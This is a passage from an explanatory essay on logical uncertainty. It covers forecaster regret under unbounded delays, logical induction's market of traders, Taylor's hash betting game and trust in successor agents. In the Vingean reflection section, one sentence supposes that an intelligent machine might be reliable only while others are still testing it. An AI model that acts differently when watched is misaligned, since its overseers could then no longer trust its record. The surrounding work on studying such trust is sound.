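| 4 (heads) | 277.75 | 101 | 1.00 | 2 |

The lead changes with each coin when every forecast counts, but Half leads throughout when only one forecast per coin counts. In that case, its expected advantage grows by 0.25 with each coin.

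Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to show that a common goal in online learning, making the expected regret per forecast go to zero, cannot be met. A forecaster's regret is its total error minus that of the best forecaster in the pool. Suppose the pool also contains a second gambler, who is always certain of tails. Since the coins are fair, no forecaster can have an expected error below 0.25 per forecast. But after each coin, one of the two gamblers has just been right on nine tenths of all the forecasts so far, so that gambler's average error is at most 0.1. The expected regret per forecast is therefore at least 0.15 after every coin, even for Half, whose forecasts are perfect.

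Counting later forecasts less can remove the gamblers' advantage, but weights that work in one environment can fail in another. If forecast n has a weight proportional to 1/n, every coin gets about the same total weight and the gamblers lose their advantage. But if there are 10^(10^k) forecasts about coin k, the weights for the latest coin again add up to about nine tenths of the total. One could choose new weights for this environment too, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that this amounts to building in the right forecaster from the start.

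Physical simulations could produce the same problem without real coins. If many large simulations contain the same chaotic component, a forecaster who bets on that component's behavior can be right or wrong about all of them at once.

EvOp avoids this with its chains of questions. It numbers its forecasters and, for squared error, gives forecaster i the score

i − j − m + Σ (error of i − error of j − ε/m²)

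against forecaster j. Here m is any positive whole number and ε is a fixed constant between 0 and 1. The sum runs over a chain of questions on which the two forecasts differ by more than 1/m. EvOp follows the forecaster whose highest score against any rival is lowest. The term ε/m² gives forecaster i a small advantage on every question, so a rival that takes longer to prove itself has to prove more. Subtracting j and m prevents EvOp from dropping a good forecaster because one of infinitely many rivals got lucky.

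Suppose Gambler is number 1, Half is number 2 and ε is 1/2. With m = 3, Gambler's score against Half starts at −4 and rises by about 0.19 per coin. EvOp would follow Gambler for about 20 to 30 coins before switching to Half, and the twentieth coin alone involves 10^19 forecasts.

In general, the time to converge depends on how quickly the delays grow. If the answer to question n arrives at time 2^n, a chain that starts with question 1 continues with questions 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the number of the next question has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues say that calling their bounds "weak" is an understatement. They leave open how to find the best available forecaster when none in the pool is exactly right.

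Later work on online learning handles unbounded delays under other conditions. In *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020), a single agent uses the delays it has observed to adjust how strongly it reacts to new feedback. It adds up the feedback it has received and assumes the worst about the rest. This method helps when only a small share of the feedback is missing. With the repeated coins, up to nine tenths is missing, and no adjustment can bring the expected regret below 0.15 per forecast.

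### Frequencies and logical relations

BenfordLearner and EvOp both learn from frequencies, but neither is designed to respect logical relations between questions. For instance, a program's output cannot be both odd and even, so the probabilities of the two should add up to at most 1. A forecaster should recognise this before it can run the program. Garrabrant and colleagues call the lack of such consistency the main drawback of BenfordLearner, and the paper on unbounded delays gives no reason to expect EvOp to be consistent in this way.

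MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) treated these as separate problems with separate solutions. Alongside EvOp, it announced an algorithm with a property called inductive coherence. Given a series of pairs of sentences that provably exclude each other, this algorithm starts to assign probabilities that fit the pattern before it has found the individual proofs. But the method for learning logical relations did not seem to help with frequencies, or vice versa, and MIRI left open whether one algorithm could do both. Later that year, Garrabrant and others showed that one could, with logical induction.

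## Logical induction and trust in a reasoner with more time

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A forecaster that gives a sentence a probability of 0.3 must buy and sell that sentence's share at 30 cents. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires that no fast trading program can make unlimited profits from the forecaster at limited risk. The paper proves from this requirement alone that the forecaster's probabilities match the frequencies of true sentences and respect logical relations between sentences.

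### Prices and traders

Each day, a deductive process adds finitely many theorems to a list, and the forecaster then assigns a probability to every sentence, including those that nobody has proved or disproved. On day n, for example, the list might contain all theorems of arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that writes a trading rule for each day n, within a time limit that grows like some fixed power of n. The rule turns the prices so far, including today's, into an order such as "buy 3 shares of A and sell 2 of B". The amounts must change continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no price that prevents the trader from profiting. For example, if the sentence is "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", a trader that bought the share below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at every price. A trader that has to move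 continuously from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

To measure risk and profit, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes all the theorems listed so far true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the set

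{ value of its holdings after day n in world W : any day n, any world W plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. If no fast trader exploits the market, the forecaster is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day risks at most 5 dollars, and gains 50 cents a day once the proof appears. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, they are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

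Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable prices for any deductive process. It lists all fast traders and pairs each one with every whole-dollar budget, a limit on how much the trader can lose. It then merges these into one large trader, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b). On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the large trader's order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, so the large trader's total profit stays below 1 dollar. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided the traders are continuous.

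This also limits what each small trader can win. Trader 10 with a budget of 5 dollars has a weight of 2^(−15). The weighted budgets of all the traders add up to 2 dollars, so the large trader cannot lose more than 2 dollars because of the other traders. Trader 10 can therefore never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^15, or 98,304 dollars. The criterion permits losses this large because it only requires them to be finite.

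### How a market differs from a mixture of programs

The traders' weights resemble those of programs in Solomonoff induction, but a trader can bet on only some questions, while a program in the mixture must give a probability for every bit. For example, a trader that knows only that a number cannot be both odd and even can sell shares in both claims whenever their combined price is above 1 dollar. Garrabrant had earlier let programs abstain from some forecasts, but he could make that method work only when the answers came promptly.

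The two methods also compute probabilities differently. A mixture averages the probabilities that its programs output. In logical induction, traders output orders to buy and sell instead of probabilities, and the market price is roughly where their weighted orders cancel out.

A logical inductor can predict ordinary sequences too. Add symbols b₁, b₂ and so on to the language, about which the axioms say nothing, and let each stand for one bit. Write P∞(x) for the price that the sentence "the bits b₁, b₂, ... begin with x" approaches as the days go on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C above zero such that, for every string x,

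P∞(x) > C × M(x),

where M is the universal prior. In the limit, the inductor's total log loss on any sequence therefore exceeds that of Solomonoff induction by at most a constant.

The reverse is false, because M loses more than P∞ by arbitrarily large margins on some strings. This is because P∞ gives a positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of settling every question of arithmetic. M cannot do this, since a program could then produce such a complete list of answers with positive probability, which is known to be impossible. But P∞ is the limit of the prices over infinitely many days, and no program can compute it exactly. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, therefore claim this kind of learning only "given enough time to think".

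### Learning a frequency

The theorem most relevant to hidden information is about sentences whose truth values look random. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences that meets three conditions.

1. A fast program can write down φₙ, in time that grows like a power of n.
2. The axioms prove or disprove each φₙ.
3. Every fast way of selecting sentences finds the same share of true ones, p.

To make the third condition exact, let a weighting assign each sentence a number wₙ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. A fast program must compute it, and it may depend continuously on the market prices up to day n. For every such weighting, the weighted share of true sentences,

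(sum of the weights of the true sentences up to n) / (sum of all weights up to n),

must tend to p. The theorem then states that the price of φₙ on day n tends to p.

To see why, suppose the price fell below p − 0.1 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy on those days, waiting for earlier answers before risking more money. By the third condition, a fraction p of its purchases would pay out, so it would gain at least 10 cents per share on average. With limited risk and unlimited profits, it would exploit the market.

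If all the sentences are theorems, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, even if the proof of φₙ takes far longer than n days to appear. The inductor learns the pattern from earlier proofs, much as it learns the frequency in the Benford test.

Garrabrant and colleagues also cover the repeated coins on which scoring by total error failed. With these coins, the share of true sentences never settles, so the third condition fails. The paper therefore limits the total weight that a weighting may place between any day n and a later day by which the answer is available. Each coin then has bounded total weight, however many forecasts are made about it, and the inductor's price for heads tends to 1/2.

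### The hash betting game as a series of sentences

*Logical Induction* doesn't discuss Taylor's game, so applying it there takes some inference. Let φᵢ be the sentence "in round i, the hash of s2 equals s1". It is true exactly when action 1 yields a reward of 1.

The main difficulty is the coin flips, because a program must be able to list the axioms, which rules out axioms that record random events. But we can replace the coin flips with fixed calculations. A fast rule produces a random-looking s1 for each round, and a slow program produces s2. In nine rounds out of ten, the slow program finds the string that hashes to s1, and in the rest it produces an unrelated string. Another slow calculation determines which rounds get the matching string. If no two strings have the same hash, this version has the same odds as Taylor's. In both, s1 is equally likely to be any string and gives no information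 about whether s2 will hash to s1.

A fast program can write down φᵢ, since the sentence needs only the code and the number of the round. Running the code shows whether φᵢ is true. The third condition is an assumption that no fast weighting can pick out rounds in which matches occur more or less than 90% of the time. Given that assumption, the price of φᵢ in round i tends to 0.9. An agent that compares this price with the safe reward of 0.5 takes action 1 in all but finitely many rounds.

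If the price stayed at 0.5 instead, a trader could stake 80% of its money on a match every round. As long as it learned each result before the next round, it would double its money about every two rounds, and it could never lose more than it started with.

This assumption is stronger than assuming the hash is one-way, because a weighting may read the market's prices, and the algorithm that sets them has far more time than any trader. In principle, the prices could reveal which rounds will match. But a trader could then use that information too, so the prices would have to become more accurate than a constant 0.9.

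Like a direct reward estimate, the price of φᵢ doesn't depend on first predicting s2. Since φᵢ mentions only the strings, the inductor can learn from rounds in which the agent chose action 0. This is an advantage over averaging past rewards, because the agent doesn't have to explore.

An agent that used a logical inductor but planned as Taylor's does could still go wrong. Its sum would use the prices of 2^i sentences, each stating that s2 is one particular string. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices come to satisfy any linear relation between sentences if a fast program can write it down and its coefficients have a bounded total size. As with optimal estimators, this result covers a sum over a few cases but not the agent's full sum, which has about 10^30 terms in round 100. To avoid the problem, the agent has to use the price of φᵢ itself.

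### Old prices in the XOR environment

In the XOR environment, SIA gave some bits a probability of 4/9 or 5/9 instead of 1/3, because the surviving programs fitted their answers to earlier guesses. A market avoids this problem by setting a new price for the old question every day.

This application is also inferred from the theorems. By day 10^k, a fast trader has time to compute f(2k+1). If f(2k+1) is 0, the bits at positions 2k+1 and 10^k are equal, so their shares must cost nearly the same. If it is 1, the bits are opposite, so the two prices must add up to nearly 1 dollar. Otherwise a trader could profit safely from the difference.

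These relations alone would allow both prices to stay at 4/9 when f(2k+1) is 0. But the bit at position 10^k is 1 a third of the time, so a share at 4/9 costs 11 cents too much. Traders who sell it will profit on average until its price falls to about 1/3. The price of the old question then has to fall too.

| Sentence | Price around day 2k+1 | Price on day 10^k if f(2k+1) = 0 | Price on day 10^k if f(2k+1) = 1 |
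|---|---|---|---|
| The bit at position 2k+1 is 1 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The bit at position 10^k is 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A trader that bought the old share at 4/9 may now have a gain or a loss, but this doesn't affect what the new share is worth. Unlike a program in SIA, a trader gains nothing by staying consistent with an earlier guess, because its total profit is the sum of its profits on each share. If it pays 4/9 for the new share, it loses 11 cents on average, whatever it already holds.

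### Expecting success from a machine one cannot predict

Taylor compared her game to a harder problem called Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about an agent whose choices one cannot predict. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described it in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) and named it after the writer Vernor Vinge. They consider an agent deciding whether to build a more intelligent successor. If the agent could predict in detail what the successor would do, it would already be as intelligent as the successor, so it has to judge the successor in abstract terms. The usual calculation of expected utility doesn't allow for this, because it goes through each action the successor might take, much as Taylor's agent goes through each value of s2.

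Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that rely on formal proofs instead. Such an agent might consider a successor that acts only when it can prove the action safe. To conclude that the successor's actions are safe, the agent has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic cannot prove this about itself in general. The agent can therefore approve successors that use weaker axioms than its own, but not one that uses the same axioms.

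Taylor's own example is an environment that contains a machine for inverting the hash. The agent sees the hash s1, and then the machine prints a string s2. The agent can't simulate the machine, but it has to estimate the expected payoff of a bet that s2 will hash to s1. The slow program in the market version of her game is such a machine, and it succeeds 90% of the time.

Suppose the machine always succeeds, though nobody can prove this in general. Each success can still be proved by running the machine and hashing its output. The sentences "the machine's output in round i hashes to s1" are then theorems that a fast program can write down. The logical inductor's probabilities for them on day i tend to 1, even if the machine needs 2^i steps and the proof appears long afterwards.

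| Sentence about the machine's output in round i | Price on day i, as i grows |
|---|---|
| The output hashes to s1 | Tends to 1 |
| The first bit of the output is 1, if that bit looks random to fast programs | Tends to 1/2 |
| The output is a particular wrong string, chosen by a fast rule | Tends to 0 |

An agent that uses these prices expects the machine to succeed without being able to name a single bit of what it will print.

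To learn this from the machine's record, the inductor needs a long series of similar questions. There may be no such series for a decision to build one successor. A record can also mislead. If the machine worked for the first 1,000 rounds and then began to fail, the price might stay high for some time after the first failure, and the theorems don't limit how long. An intelligent agent might have reasons to be reliable only while others were still testing it.

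### Trust in one's own later prices

The inductor itself will have more time on later days, and here Garrabrant and colleagues can prove more. Let f(n) be a day after day n, such as day 2^n. (One must be able to compute f(n) in time that grows like a power of f(n).) Write E for the inductor's expectation on day n. Roughly, the self-trust theorem states that

E(φₙ is true and its price on day f(n) is above p) ≥ p × E(its price on day f(n) is above p),

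apart from an error that tends to 0. So if the inductor asks how likely φₙ is, supposing that its later price will be above 0.95, the answer is at least about 0.95. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance of such a later price. It must then give at least 0.855 to the combination of a high later price and a true sentence.

The exact theorem gives only partial weight to a later price just above p, rising to full weight over a small margin. A sharp cut-off would make the theorem false. For example, let φₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and the inductor should not defer to that price. The gradual weighting allows this exception.

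By a related theorem, today's price is close to the price the inductor expects on any such later day. In the XOR environment, for example, the old question's price is 4/9 at first. Later it is 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3, which averages 4/9.

The inductor's later self can take the place of the hash inverter. The paper doesn't give this example, but it follows from the theorems. Let φₙ be the sentence "the string that hashes to s1 in round n begins with 1". If the first bit looks random to fast programs, the inductor can't do better on day n than a price of about 1/2 for φₙ. By day 2^n a fast trader has time to try all 2^n strings, so the price will be close to 0 or 1. On day n the inductor can't predict which, but it should already pay nearly 1 dollar for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if its answer on day 2^n is correct.

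This is the kind of abstract reasoning Taylor asked for, but the theorem covers only a logical inductor's trust in its own later prices. The inductor defers to those prices because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference between its earlier and later prices. That argument doesn't apply to an outside machine with more time, so trust in the machine has to be based on its record.

In the comments on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of *Logical Induction*, described a different way of benefiting from another reasoner. If a fast program could reproduce the methods mathematicians use to guess at truths they cannot yet prove, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to be at least as accurate as the guesses. This works only for reasoners whose methods fit within the traders' time limit, which excludes a machine that inverts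 one-way functions.

### Speed, finite time and decisions

All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could ruin every price on the 23rd day and the forecaster would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from one day's mistakes. None of the theorems gives a round by which the price of a match will be above 0.5.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. To keep traders within their budgets, it checks their holdings in every plausible world. If they have traded in 300 sentences, it may have to check up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of true and false. It then finds the prices by trying one set of prices after another.

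Even a better algorithm would have to be slower than the traders. Suppose an inductor could compute its prices in polynomial time, and consider, for each day, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader with somewhat more time, still polynomial, could run the inductor in advance. If it found a price below 50 cents, it would buy, and otherwise it would sell. It would gain at least 50 cents each time, and it would limit its risk by waiting for each answer before trading again. The continuity condition would not prevent this, since each order would be a fixed number that didn't respond to the market. This is Putnam's argument with a trader in place of the sequence constructed to make its predictor fail.

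A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* regards this gap as a fundamental weakness. The commenter argues that any agent we can run is one of the fast strategies, and that a theory that ranks all fast strategies using more time than any of them has can only explain the advantage that comes from the extra time. Another commenter replied that chess programs do well with a shortened version of an ideal search through all possible games. The first answered that the same ideal has many approximations, some good and some bad, so being an approximation doesn't explain why a program works.

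I think this is a good objection to using the algorithm as a blueprint, but the criterion is still useful for finding errors in fast forecasters. If a fast forecaster priced a match in round 20 at 0.00000095, a far simpler trader that bought a share every round would get rich.

Real observations are a further problem because the axioms cannot record random events. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could feed an inductor one random bit a day, but they leave out the details. Conditioning on the displayed string is not enough either. In round 100, this would mean dividing one price of about 2^(−100) by another, and the theorems allow errors much larger than these prices.

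Finally, an agent needs more than good prices to decide what to do. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to think about. Mike Shulman noted in the comments on Yuan's post that one can't direct it to look for evidence on a chosen question. An agent that needs to know about round 100 has to wait until the market reaches that question.

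Choosing between actions is easy in Taylor's game because the strings alone determine what reward action 1 would give. When the reward depends on what the agent does, the price of "if the agent takes action 1, the reward is 1" may not show what action 1 would give. In logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so once the inductor is sure that the agent will take action 0, it prices both this sentence and "if the agent takes action 1, the reward is 0" close to 1 dollar. Dividing the price of "action 1 and a reward of 1" by the price of "action 1" doesn't help either, because both are close to 0 and small errors can make the ratio almost anything. The agent could take action 1 at random now and then, as Taylor's agent does, to keep those prices away from 0. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how an inductor should answer questions about actions that the agent will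 certainly not take.
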